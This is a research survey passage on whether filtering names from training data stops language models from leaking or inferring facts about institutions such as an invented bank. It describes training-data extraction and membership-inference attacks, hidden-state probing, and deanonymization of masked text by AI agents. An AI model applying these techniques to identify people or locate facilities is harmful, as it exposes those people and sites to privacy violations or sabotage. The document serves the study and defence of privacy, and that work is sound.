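Larger models recall more rare facts, but in 2022 recall improved so slowly with size that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. Better training data and methods have probably lowered that figure. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about obscure subjects, notes that models tend to confuse these subjects with more popular ones. A model asked about Pellworth's control room might describe the one at a better-known port.

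### Differential privacy

Deduplication limits how many times a passage can influence a model. Differential privacy limits how much each passage can influence it, and provides a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The unit might be a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can tell from the finished model whether a particular unit was in the corpus.

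The usual method changes how training adjusts the parameters. For each text in a batch, the software calculates a gradient, which is a list of the adjustments that would make that text more probable. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the effect of a single text, but it does not increase with the number of texts that push the parameters the same way, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in thousands of them.

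Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, used this method throughout the pretraining of a Google model with 1 billion parameters. At its release, it was the largest open model trained this way from the start. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Corbel's account number has 12 digits, so a random guess is right once in a trillion tries. If the number appeared in only one training sequence, the guarantee would limit the chance of VaultGemma producing it on a single try to about one in 8.5 billion. If it appeared in k sequences, the standard way to extend the guarantee gives

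chance ≤ e^(kε) × 10⁻¹² + k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ

The limit weakens very quickly:

| Sequences containing the number | Upper limit on the chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8.5 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 600 million |
| 7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 12 or more | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chance could be far lower. But the guarantee would not usefully protect a number copied 50 times unless deduplication had first removed most of the copies. Even a page with no copies on the web could realistically appear in seven sequences, because Sinha and colleagues included some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. Each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

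The guarantee is not meant to hide who runs the port. It requires only that removing any one of the 10,000 articles make little difference to the model, which would still learn the fact from the other 9,999.

In principle, a developer could treat all the text in the corpus that mentions Corbel as the unit. The model would then have to be nearly the same as one trained without any text about the bank, which is close to the goal of entity filtering. But the developer would first have to find all that text, using the same detectors that miss names in ordinary filtering. Hiding the combined effect of thousands of documents would also require so much noise that the model would probably learn very little about anything.

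Even the protection of single sequences is expensive. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Easy science questions | Everyday situations | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
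| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Guessing would score about 25 percent on the questions about science and everyday situations, which have about four options each. The gap is largest on trivia, as expected if the noise mainly suppresses particular facts. But the model is also much worse at science and common sense, which an entity filter should leave intact. Some of the gap may come from other differences, because VaultGemma used the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2.

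Sinha and colleagues detected no memorization in VaultGemma. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models all reproduced some passages. Researchers who later attacked VaultGemma with more targeted queries recovered some memorized text, though less than from comparable models.

Differential privacy can suppress facts that it does not guarantee to hide. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about newer AI products and related topics. GPT-J's original training data contained nothing from after 2020. They chose overlapping articles so that a fact about a product could appear in several places. They then had the model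 write articles on the same topics and checked whether its statements were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct statements from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With differential privacy at an ε of 8, the share was 31.6 percent, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about the new topics.

In a further experiment, Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often facts appeared. A model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and under stricter settings it did not learn even facts that appeared much more often. This could keep a model from learning about an obscure bank, but it would remove harmless facts just as readily. The models in the study also made more false statements, rather than simply leaving out what they had not learned. A model trained this way might therefore give a wrong address for Corbel's data centre, possibly one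 that belongs to somebody else.

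## What a model still learns from scrubbed text

In 2023, Lukas and colleagues ran an early test of whether scrubbing stops a model from leaking names. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and online reviews of doctors and other health services. They also fine-tuned copies on scrubbed text, with [MASK] as the placeholder.

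Their scrubber looked for 21 kinds of detail, including organisations, buildings, dates and ordinal numbers. In the invented paragraph about Corbel Savings Bank, it would probably have masked "March 2024" as well as the names, and perhaps the "third" in "third-largest".

### Attacks on a scrubbed model

For the extraction attack, the researchers had the model generate about four million tokens without a prompt and counted how many names from the training data appeared in the output. They excluded names that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, such as those of celebrities.

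In reconstruction, the attacker has to fill a gap in a training sentence. The attacker had the model continue the text before the gap 64 times, collected the names that came up, and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. In inference, the attacker chose in the same way from a list of 100 names that included the right one.

Lukas and colleagues also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular sentence was in the training data. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random training sentence above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5.

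These are the results for people's names in the court cases, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters:

| Test | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Names in the training data that the attacker extracted | 23% | 0% |
| Generated names that were in the training data | 30% | 0% |
| Gaps filled correctly without a list | 18% | 0% |
| Gaps filled correctly from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
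| Membership inference score | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The 1 percent is what an attacker would get by picking from the list at random, and the zeros show that scrubbing works on names the tagger can find. The second result is almost true by definition, because the same tagger was used to scrub the text and to identify leaks. If it missed a name, the name stayed in the training data, and the tagger would probably miss it in the model's output too.

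Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They cite tests in which taggers found 77 to 93 percent of the details people had marked, and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage. A better test would check the output against names people had marked by hand, or against invented names planted in the text.

The membership score depends less on the tagger, because the attack uses whole sentences. The score of 0.82 shows that the model retained a lot about the text around the masks. A model trained on the scrubbed paragraph about Corbel could similarly learn that some bank received an emergency credit line from its regulator, so an entity filter would work only if nobody could tell which bank it was.

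The attacker also extracted 16.3 percent of the organisation names and 14.1 percent of the case numbers from a model trained on the original court cases. A differentially private model still leaked 4.1 percent of the organisation names.

In the unscrubbed models, a name that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel had found that leaks of whole passages rose much more steeply with repetition in models trained from scratch. If the proportional relationship holds for institutions, a filter that misses 2 percent of mentions of a bank would reduce leaks of its name by about 98 percent.

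### Removing one detail can expose another

A developer might test a finished model, find that it reveals certain details, and retrain it without them. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested this with email addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They then had the model continue 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

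The researchers deleted every address they found and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining, and different prompts might have revealed more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Some of this could have been chance, since two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. To check, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models without removing anything. In all five comparisons, the models trained after a removal exposed more unique addresses than these controls.

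The original model already gave the newly exposed addresses higher probabilities than it gave to addresses that never appeared. Removing the most exposed addresses seems to have led the model to produce the next most likely ones.

Another experiment in the same study is more encouraging for an entity filter. The researchers trained ten models on the same text but included more addresses each time, from a tenth of the pool to all of it. When the models chose words partly at random, the attack recovered 283 addresses from the model trained on the whole pool and only 57 from the one trained on half. The attack also recovered over seven times as many of the addresses in the first tenth when the model had trained on the other nine tenths as well.

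Removing a few details from the training data can make a model leak others, but a model trained on far fewer details of the same type probably leaks fewer overall. An entity filter that removed nearly every account number would therefore probably reduce leaks overall. It would still be hard to predict which of the remaining numbers might leak, so a developer who removed Corbel's account number after a failed test would need to test again for other banks' numbers.

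Later training can also make a model reveal details that it did not reveal at first. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on other text, often text containing the same first name. When they removed the later text that shared names with these addresses, only 10 became extractable. A developer who tests a model after pretraining should therefore test it again after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data contains nothing sensitive.

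### Memory or a good guess

A model can output a correct email address without having memorized it. Almost anyone could guess Ingrid Pask's address from her name and her employer's web domain. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much apparent leakage is such guesswork. The study covers three multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, across 32 languages. The models' training corpus is public, so the researchers could check which details it contained.

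They measured how much of each answer the prompt gave away:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer / length of the answer

They adapted this formula to suit email addresses and phone numbers. In the basic version, the overlap is 0.9 if the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last digit.

Luo and colleagues first gave the models the 100 tokens that came before each detail in the training corpus. The largest model completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

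When given a person's name and asked for the email address, the models answered correctly less than 0.1 percent of the time. About 80 percent of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly in common formats such as first name, dot, last name. The models could also produce addresses that were not in their training data if the prompt revealed enough. When the researchers asked for lists of addresses without naming anyone, the few correct answers included generic ones beginning with "info" or "service".

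These results are compatible with those of Lukas and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on small collections and excluded names that the model could guess beforehand. Luo and colleagues studied only pretraining, where each document is a tiny part of the corpus. Their membership inference scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, compared with 0.96 for Lukas and colleagues' unscrubbed model. Pretrained models can still memorize details. Wei and colleagues' models completed random IDs, which nobody could guess, when the training text repeated them often enough.

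Entity filtering can remove details a model would otherwise memorize, but it can't stop the model from guessing them. A filtered model could still guess Ingrid Pask's email address if a user supplied her name and the Authority's domain. It could not guess Corbel's account number unless the prompt contained most of it. Tests of a filter should include invented institutions that were never in the corpus, to measure how often a model guesses correctly.

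### Working out a fact from scattered clues

Sometimes many documents together imply a fact that none of them states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn such a fact in training. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codenames such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these cities and others whose names they left in.

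Each example gave only one distance or direction. In principle, a few distances are enough to locate a place. All the points at a given distance from Sydney form a circle on the globe. A second city's circle crosses it at no more than two points, and a third circle usually shows which point is right. To make the task harder, the researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances. The models saw 5,045 examples for each hidden city.

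When the researchers then asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They also answered questions about the city's country and typical food. On a multiple-choice food question whose wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent. None of the training examples mentioned food, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

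The models seem to have worked out the cities during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in an ordinary GPT-3.5's prompt, again without written reasoning, it essentially failed. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 predicted distances with an average error of about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic functions could often write down a simple function, such as adding 14, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way, because realistic cases would require much more complex reasoning. That judgement is now two years old, and current models are far more capable.

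In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city test on a smaller model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The model almost never identified the hidden city when they fine-tuned all its layers, but sometimes did when they fine-tuned a single middle layer.

Wang and colleagues found that such training mostly added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. They could also train the list directly, adding it wherever the codename appeared. Their explanation is that the model already represents Tokyo, for example, internally, and that training steers the codename towards that representation.

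Researchers have also found models drawing conclusions about themselves from their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work in which a model trained on examples of insecure code later called its own code insecure. This is weaker evidence about filtering, because the model was describing its own behaviour, not a fact that someone had removed from the data.

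The city experiment closely resembles a corpus with consistent pseudonyms. "City 50337" meant the same place in every example, just as "Halden Mutual Bank" could stand for Corbel in every document. Placeholders that reset for each document should make the inference much harder, because they would no longer link clues from different documents.

Another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks suggests that models can sometimes infer what has been removed from scrubbed text. They trained models on the outputs of two hidden functions without naming either function or indicating that there were two. The models identified the right pair more often than chance, though they did poorly overall.

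### What the model has to know already

The models in the city experiment had learned a great deal about Paris before fine-tuning. The task required knowing roughly where the reference cities are, that a large city called Paris lies at the right distance from them, and what people eat there. The training examples supplied only the link between Paris and the codename.

None of these experiments tested a model that had never seen the name "Paris". Such a model could probably still infer from the distances and general geography that the hidden city was in northern France, and it might even describe the food. But distances do not contain the letters of a name, so the model could not output "Paris" unless someone supplied the word. This is the limit Drexler described, that reasoning alone cannot supply contingent information.

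Removing Corbel's name from the whole corpus is therefore safer than removing it only from sensitive documents. If the name remains in a harmless ranking of Ostmere's lenders, a model could connect it to "the third-largest lender" in a document about the credit line. With every mention gone, the model can learn only that some bank of that rank received the credit.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) examined how prior knowledge affects a model's ability to combine facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

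Models did much better when one of the facts came from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language, because it already knew who created Python. The successful answers about food in the city experiment fit this pattern, since the codename was new but the model already knew each country's food. Models could also combine two new facts if both appeared in the same training document.

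Other studies found that models struggle to combine new facts without writing out their reasoning. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the birth years of some invented people and on who shared a birth year with whom. The model worked out the missing years 5 percent of the time, the same rate as guessing, but was right every time when the facts were in the prompt.

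*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difficulty after pretraining. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, most models scored close to chance on two-step questions when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The paper adds that larger models trained on more data may well do better.

This gives obscure institutions some protection, but less than you would infer from the scores, because the models were tested without written reasoning, which current models routinely use. When Balesni and colleagues let their models reason step by step, accuracy on the same invented facts was high.

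Suppose the filter misses one article naming Brack Systems as the host of Corbel's payment software, and a trade directory lists 18 Tannery Road as Brack's only data centre. A model that writes out its reasoning could recall the first fact, then the second, and give the address, even if no sentence in the corpus connects Corbel to Tannery Road.

Removing "Brack Systems" from both documents would break the chain, however well the model reasons. But a filter aimed only at banks and regulators would leave that name in place. To protect a bank, a developer may have to remove the names of its suppliers too, which would remove a lot of ordinary business news.

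### Hidden states and facts about firms

A model can learn more than its answers show. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England wanted to know whether language models could help fill gaps in statistics. They looked for economic data in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text.

They gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 the names of nearly 2,000 companies listed in the United States and asked for financial figures from 2022. They also took 4,096 numbers from the model's hidden state at the end of each question and fitted a simple formula that predicted the figure from these numbers:

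estimate = a + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + … + b₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

Here the h values come from the hidden state, and the researchers chose a and the b values using companies whose figures they already knew. They then tested the formula on other companies. In the table below, a score of 1 means the estimates rank the companies perfectly, and 0 means they are no use for ranking.

| Figure | Model's answer | Estimate from hidden state |
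|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Market value | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Return on assets | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Costs as a share of revenue | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Share price relative to book value | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Estimates from the hidden state were better than the model's answers on every figure in the table except the last. The difference was greatest for costs as a share of revenue, where the model's answers were worthless. Across the study's datasets, which also covered regional statistics, the formula needed only about 50 known examples to beat the answers on nearly every measure. The researchers also tested QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length before answering. Its answers were not consistently better than those of the ordinary Qwen model it was based on, and estimates from the ordinary model's hidden states were better than either model's answers on most figures.

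The model may not have memorized these figures. If it has learned that a company runs supermarkets, its hidden state may reflect the high costs typical of supermarkets. An entity filter is meant to preserve such general knowledge, so a model trained on filtered text might make similar estimates from a description that omits the company's name.

Buckmann and colleagues used unfiltered models and gave them the companies' names, so their results do not show how much would remain after filtering. But their method could usefully test a filter. A developer could train one model on filtered text and another on the original, then compare how well their hidden states predict facts about the institutions on the developer's list. If the filtered model refused to discuss Corbel but its hidden state still predicted the bank's size and profitability, the filter would have worked less well than the refusals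 suggested.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can extract information this way. The developer and anyone who downloads an open model have that access, but ordinary users of a closed model don't. The method also suits some facts better than others. A rough estimate of which banks are least profitable could help someone trying to start a bank run, but an account number is useless to a thief unless it is exact.

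## Recognising masked people, offices and places

Even after a flawless name detector had masked it, the invented paragraph would still begin "[ORGANISATION 1], the third-largest lender in [COUNTRY 1]". Anyone who works out the country can then find Corbel Savings Bank in a ranking of that country's lenders. Most re-identification works like this, by eliminating candidates until very few fit the text.

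### Narrowing the candidates

Suppose a masked article describes one of 500 companies. It mentions the company's sector, which fits one company in eleven, so about 45 remain. It also mentions a region, and one in twenty of those 45 is based there, which leaves about two. Neither detail reveals much alone. In general,

candidates left = N × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

where N is the number of candidates at the start, and each f is the share of the remaining candidates that fits one more quasi-identifier.

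Each share has to be a share of the remaining candidates, because details often overlap. If the sector is fishing and the region is a stretch of coast, half of the 45 companies might be there, leaving about 22. Unrelated details usually narrow the list faster.

Institutions are easier to single out than people because there are fewer of them. If each detail halves the list, it takes about 33 details to find one person among eight billion, but only five or six to find one bank in a country with 40. A placeholder such as [BANK] can even make the search easier by narrowing the list to banks.

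In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) had law students try to identify masked details in court rulings. One ruling gave only the first letter of a city, "B". Two cities in the court's district began with that letter, but the ruling also mentioned the city's population, which fitted only one of them.

The publisher of a database can calculate in advance how far an attacker could narrow the list of candidates. The k-anonymity standard requires that the details always leave at least k candidates. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, argues that nobody can calculate this for ordinary prose, because its quasi-identifiers have no recognisable form and nobody can measure what an attacker already knows. Researchers therefore attack masked texts and count how often they succeed.

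### An outsider or the trained model

Such attacks could test whether an outsider with the masked text and access to other sources can recover the names, or whether a model trained on the masked text can recover names it has never seen. These tests differ because the outsider can look up a ranking of lenders, while the model has only what the filter left in its training data.

Nearly all the research concerns outsiders, including most of the finance studies that hide company names. For an entity filter, the trained model matters more, because developers rarely publish their training corpora and an outsider with web access could usually read the unmasked article. Results for outsiders are still useful because they indicate how much identifying detail masking leaves for a model to learn.

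These results need careful interpretation because the attacker is often a language model trained on ordinary, unmasked text. It may identify a masked person using information learned from that text, which a model trained only on filtered text could not do.

### Anonymous profiles and interviews

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymised online profiles. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed the names, links and usernames, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, and was right 90 percent of the time when it named someone. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

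In an experiment without web search, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the system set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the matching accounts. An older method found 0.1 percent.

The older method was adapted from an attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. It compares fixed lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, so it can't use most of what people write. On the Netflix ratings, the gap between old and new methods is much smaller. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents identified 79.2 percent of people when they had very few ratings for each, compared with 56.0 percent for a classical method. Language models seem to help most when the clues are in prose, which makes up most training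 data.

Lermen and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. At 90 percent precision, their system found 68.3 percent of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55.2 percent among 89,000. The attack weakened only slowly as the list grew, and a list of the banks in a country is far shorter than either of these. Additional clues helped a lot. When the researchers matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, they found 3.1 percent of users whose two profiles shared one film and 48.1 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more. An institution that appears in many detailed articles probably resembles the second group.

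The researchers warn that their test profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. They expect the error rate to carry over to real attacks better than the success rate. The profiles also differ from entity-filtered text, because the researchers left in employers, universities and the names of acquaintances, many of which a thorough filter would remove.

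Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether AI models could identify people from interviews stripped of all names and other direct identifiers. They had a language model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. The best models, with web search, identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews.

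The researchers then used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. Average accuracy across twelve model set-ups fell only from 75.1 to 62.0 percent. Presidio had changed 0.42 percent of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and the years it lasted.

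Other edits protected people better. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the phrases that had identified people. Removing those phrases changed 2.64 percent of the characters and reduced average accuracy to 35.1 percent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones had about the same effect, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. A developer who changed Corbel's country but left a dozen true details about the bank might have the same problem.

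Masked people are also easier to identify if they have published more. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used AI agents to link six of 24 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and released, to specific scientific works. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with people in other occupations, they verified matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. Scientists are easier to identify because they publish descriptions of their work under their own names, as banks and regulators do.

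### Facts left in medical records

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much someone could learn from a masked record once they had found the right one. They found that a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service left 74 percent of the information in a medical dataset unprotected. This result, too, concerns an outsider who has the masked text, not a model trained on it.

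To get the figure, they used a language model to split each original record into single claims, such as a symptom or a test result. They assumed that the attacker already knew three claims about a patient, chosen at random and reworded. Software searched the masked dataset for the record closest in meaning to those claims. A language model then scored each claim in the original record against the retrieved record, from 0 if the information was the same to 1 if the retrieved record did not support the claim. The average was 0.26, which the researchers read as 74 percent of the information remaining.

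Unmasked records scored 0.15 under the same procedure, partly because the search sometimes found the wrong patient. The test could therefore have detected at most about 85 percent, and the tool lowered that by only 11 percentage points. With three claims, the software found the right record 92 percent of the time before masking and 79 percent afterwards.

The patients came from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. These descriptions contain many symptoms but few names or addresses, so a tool for removing names had little to remove. A more thorough method, in which GPT-4o repeatedly guessed personal attributes and rewrote the text to hide them, raised the score to 0.53.

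The 74 percent would not necessarily be a failure for an entity filter, because much of what an article says about Corbel is economics that the filter should keep, whereas a patient's symptoms are themselves the secret. The 79 percent is more worrying, because it suggests that someone who knows a few facts about a bank could find the masked article about it and read any particulars the filter had missed.

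### Court rulings

Courts in Switzerland and Germany mask names before they publish rulings, so researchers have a large supply of real masked text. Two Swiss researchers, Vokinger and Mühlematter, studied appeals by drug companies against prices set by the Federal Office of Public Health. In *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, Kettiger (2022) reports that they re-identified the company and the drug in 84 percent of cases from 2000 to 2018. Deuber and colleagues report that the two researchers allowed an hour for each ruling and compared its unmasked details with official data from the public health office.

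In other Swiss work, researchers took project numbers from rulings about public contracts, looked them up in a procurement database, and so identified some of the companies. Kettiger calls register and case numbers a proven way to identify masked parties. This is another reason for a filter to remove whole types of number, including those that would be useless to a thief or a saboteur.

Results for individuals are less consistent. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, gave language models 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and asked for the masked names. The court, which knew the answers, confirmed that the models had correctly identified one person. The researchers also tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, but it refused to guess.

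The researchers then chose seven rulings that they had already linked to newspaper coverage by hand. No model identified anyone from the ruling alone. When software also supplied relevant passages from a collection of news articles, GPT-4 got at least part of the right name in five of the seven cases. The researchers had gathered roughly a hundred articles about each case. No single article was enough to identify the person, so the information, though all public, had to be brought together first.

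Famous people were much easier to identify. Given the opening of a masked Wikipedia biography and several guesses, GPT-4 produced at least part of the right name for 71 percent of people. Paraphrasing the biographies made little difference for the models researchers tested this way. GPT-4 had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia with the names in place, so this result shows how well a model can match a description to someone named in its training data.

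The best comparison between people, companies, public bodies and places comes from an experiment by Deuber and colleagues. They recruited 54 law students, gave them up to 35 minutes for each of several rulings, and let them search the internet. The 50 rulings contained 484 masked details. Students were fairly confident that they had identified 184 of these, and the researchers found enough evidence to check 120 of the 184. Counting each student's answers separately, the researchers could check 294 answers and confirmed 262.

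Several students worked on each ruling, so several people had a chance to identify each detail. The table shows the share of these chances that led to a confirmed identification, calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Masked detail | Identified |
|---|---|
| City | about 20% |
| Court or other authority | about 17% |
| Company or other organisation | about 10% |
| Person | about 8% |
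| ID number | about 5% |

Students identified cities and authorities about twice as often as people. Some of these successes were due to careless masking, such as when the court left a name in place elsewhere in the ruling. By the same calculation, students identified about 23 percent of details when the court had kept initials or another part of the original, about 10 percent when it had replaced the whole name with a label such as "City1", and about 6 percent when it had used a neutral mark. A developer who replaced "Corbel Savings Bank" with "C. S. B." would therefore leave a substantial clue to the bank's identity.

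The difference between labels and neutral marks is less certain, because the courts used different methods for different kinds of detail. Deuber and colleagues still recommend neutral marks for automated masking, though these would make training text harder to follow.

Each attempt on a ruling cost about seven euros, and the students had little experience with this work. In 2022, Kettiger considered it impossible to build a general re-identification tool at reasonable cost. The agents that Lermen and colleagues tested four years later worked on many kinds of profile for a few dollars per profile. The low success rates in the older court studies therefore probably understate what an outsider could do now.

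### Offices and their holders

Masking an official's name does little if the text still describes the office. In the version with numbered placeholders, [PERSON 1] heads [ORGANISATION 2] and approved a credit line in March 2024. A reader who recognises the organisation as the Ostmere Banking Authority can check a list of its past heads and find that Ingrid Pask held the post that month. Removing the date would leave every former head as a candidate, but most such lists are short.

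Judges in Germany are exposed in a similar way, because fixed rules determine which judges hear which cases. A reader who knows the court and the type of case may be able to identify the judge from the official schedule. Deuber and colleagues used such legal rules to confirm many of the students' answers, often with the help of an official directory. They note that authorities nearly always have information online and often include a place in their names.

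Privacy rules tend to leave the names of offices and places in the text. Kettiger (2024), in *Verantwortlichkeit und Vorgehen von sekundären Entscheiddatenbanken*, quotes a Swiss rule under which courts generally mask the names of individuals but not those of lower courts, authorities, municipalities or localities. That makes sense for a ruling about a private dispute, where the authority's name doesn't need protection. But a detector trained on text masked under such a rule would learn to keep much of what an entity filter should remove.

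The legal standard is also too weak for an entity filter, which has to account for people who are deliberately trying to identify the institution. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court considers masking adequate if identifying the person would take more effort than an interested outsider would reasonably make. In a 2014 decision, it said that masking is usually sufficient if it prevents chance discoveries.

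To hide an official's identity, a developer would therefore have to make the office vague as well, for example by writing "a senior official" instead of "the head of the banking regulator". A model could still learn from the edited sentence that troubled banks sometimes get emergency credit. But it would learn less about which public body makes that decision, and the filter should preserve general knowledge of that kind.

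### Facilities and their surroundings

A masked facility can be recognised by its function, size and neighbours, and it rarely moves. Suppose a masked planning notice describes a large data centre beside a river and next to a railway line. If Ostmere has 60 data centres and one in five is that large, 12 remain. If one in four of those is beside a river, three remain, and anyone with a map may find that only one of them is next to a railway line.

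Water depth could identify an oil platform such as Houchin in the same way, since RAND found its depth on an ordinary nautical chart.

Researchers seem to have studied masked facilities much less than masked people. The nearest evidence from text concerns cities and organisations. Evert describes an experiment in which six people tried to identify what had been masked in ten German rulings, which the researchers had chosen because they contained many risky quasi-identifiers. They identified no private individuals, but they worked out one city from its rent index, which included average costs and a type of area marked "red", and recognised an insurance company from the format of its case reference. A list of words to remove is unlikely to include either clue.

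The attackers also mistook an invented insurer's name for a real company's, and wrongly matched a road accident to press reports of a similar one exactly a month away. False matches could matter for an entity filter too, since someone might attribute a weakness described in a masked text to a bank that doesn't have it.

Nyffenegger and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models inferred Reddit users' location, age and gender, but not their names, from their comments. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model identified a city behind a codename from its distances to other cities.

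Photographs offer a rough comparison, because a street sign is like a name and the surroundings are like quasi-identifiers. In *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), researchers asked models to locate 120 Korean street scenes with and without their readable text. Google's Gemini placed 49.2 percent of the original photographs within 20 kilometres of the correct location, and 44.2 percent when the text was hidden. Within one kilometre, the figure fell from 23.3 to 17.5 percent. Hiding the text helped, but most of the model's accuracy came from the rest of the picture.

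These photographs show whole streets, while a sentence about a data centre usually contains far less information. A filter could therefore protect a facility that the corpus mentions only briefly. It would have more trouble with one that appears in long planning documents, which describe the surroundings in detail.

### A model that has never seen the names

None of these experiments tested a model trained only on masked text. A model trained that way could not produce a name missing from its training text, such as "Corbel Savings Bank".

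An attacker may not need the name, though. Someone who wants to disrupt Corbel already knows the bank's name and is looking for the address of its data centre. They can replace the name with a description and ask where the third-largest lender in Ostmere runs its payment systems. Lermen and colleagues, in their closed experiment, and Xin and colleagues, in their medical study, likewise started with facts about a known person and looked for the anonymous text about them.

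If the filter had missed the address, the model's ability to answer would depend on how many institutions shared the description in the training text. With "Ostmere" left in place, "the third-largest lender in Ostmere" would fit only one bank, and the model could learn to associate the address with that description. If the filter also masked the country, "the third-largest lender in [COUNTRY 1]" would fit one bank in nearly every country, and the model would probably mix up what it had learned about them.

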